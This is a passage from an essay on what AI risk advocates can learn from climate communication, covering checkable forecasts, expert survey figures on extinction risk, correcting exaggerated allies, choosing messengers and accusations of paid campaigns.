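Hansen's forecast showed the value of predictions that other people can check. Such forecasts are useful only if something measurable changes well before the catastrophe, as temperature does. AI has no equally good measure, but it has several partial ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI improved slowly, and to $70 billion if it improved rapidly. The experts also gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in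 damage.

The institute also decided in advance what would count, unlike the man who repaints the date on his placard. Its survey asked whether a major government would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The institute did not count the order, because Anthropic had already released both models.

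Extinction estimates are much harder to check. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance within a decade and another gives it none. Survival would have had a 90 percent chance on the first forecast and 100 percent on the second, so if humanity survives, the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second fall by only a tenth. Advocates can therefore apply this lesson to AI's abilities and smaller harms, but should not present an extinction estimate as a tested forecast. They should also state in full what will happen by each date, so that nobody mistakes a deadline for action for a prediction that the world will end then.

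### Correcting allies and citing experts

Contrarians still use Greta Thunberg's 2018 post. Scientists quickly corrected Hallam, which lets their defenders distinguish climate science from him. But Hallam's claims continued to circulate, so these cases are better evidence that uncorrected mistakes do harm than that corrections help.

A correction also requires agreed evidence. AI risk advocates have it for quotations, dates and test results, but not for the size of the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, far above the median of 5 percent in the 2023 survey. Other advocates cannot prove him wrong the way scientists could with Hallam, but they can point out that most researchers give much lower figures. That is worth doing even when the higher number would attract more attention.

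Advocates can copy the climate movement's accuracy about expert opinion more easily than its slogan that 97 percent of climate scientists agree. Even that slogan barely increased support for climate action, and it depends on a large majority of experts agreeing on a clear fact. AI researchers have no such majority, so it would be false to say that "scientists agree that AI will kill us." Advocates can accurately say that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but they should add that the answers vary with the wording of the question.

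Advocates should also avoid treating the people around them as typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before the discussion, about three times the average among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the researchers were asked a slightly different question. Still, someone who goes to many such events could greatly overestimate how worried experts are.

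### Messengers and motives

Katharine Hayhoe's lectures changed many evangelical students' minds about warming, but Pope Francis's encyclical seems to have done little to change conservative Catholics' views. A messenger from the listeners' own group has the best chance of persuading them when they don't already see the issue as belonging to the other party. When evangelical leaders launched their climate initiative in 2006, the parties had already been moving apart on the issue for years.

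The parties still held similar views on AI in 2025, so this is the lesson that suits AI risk advocates best, and President Trump's posts may have made it more urgent. Conservative speakers could discuss AI with Republicans before the subject becomes a test of party loyalty. Religious speakers could do the same with their congregations, but they would need to be careful with talk of the end times, because critics would quote it as proof that AI safety is a religion.

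AI risk advocates have the least to gain from copying the claim that critics are paid. Describing the tobacco industry's tactics helped readers resist a misleading climate article, but those tactics were well documented and the tobacco industry was mostly on one side. In September 2026, people who warned about AI and people who attacked them accused each other of running paid campaigns. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks, but concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded.

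If a company has paid for an article or an advertisement, advocates should publish the evidence. They should not assume that a company has paid Pinker or Marcus, whose objections would need an answer even if one had.
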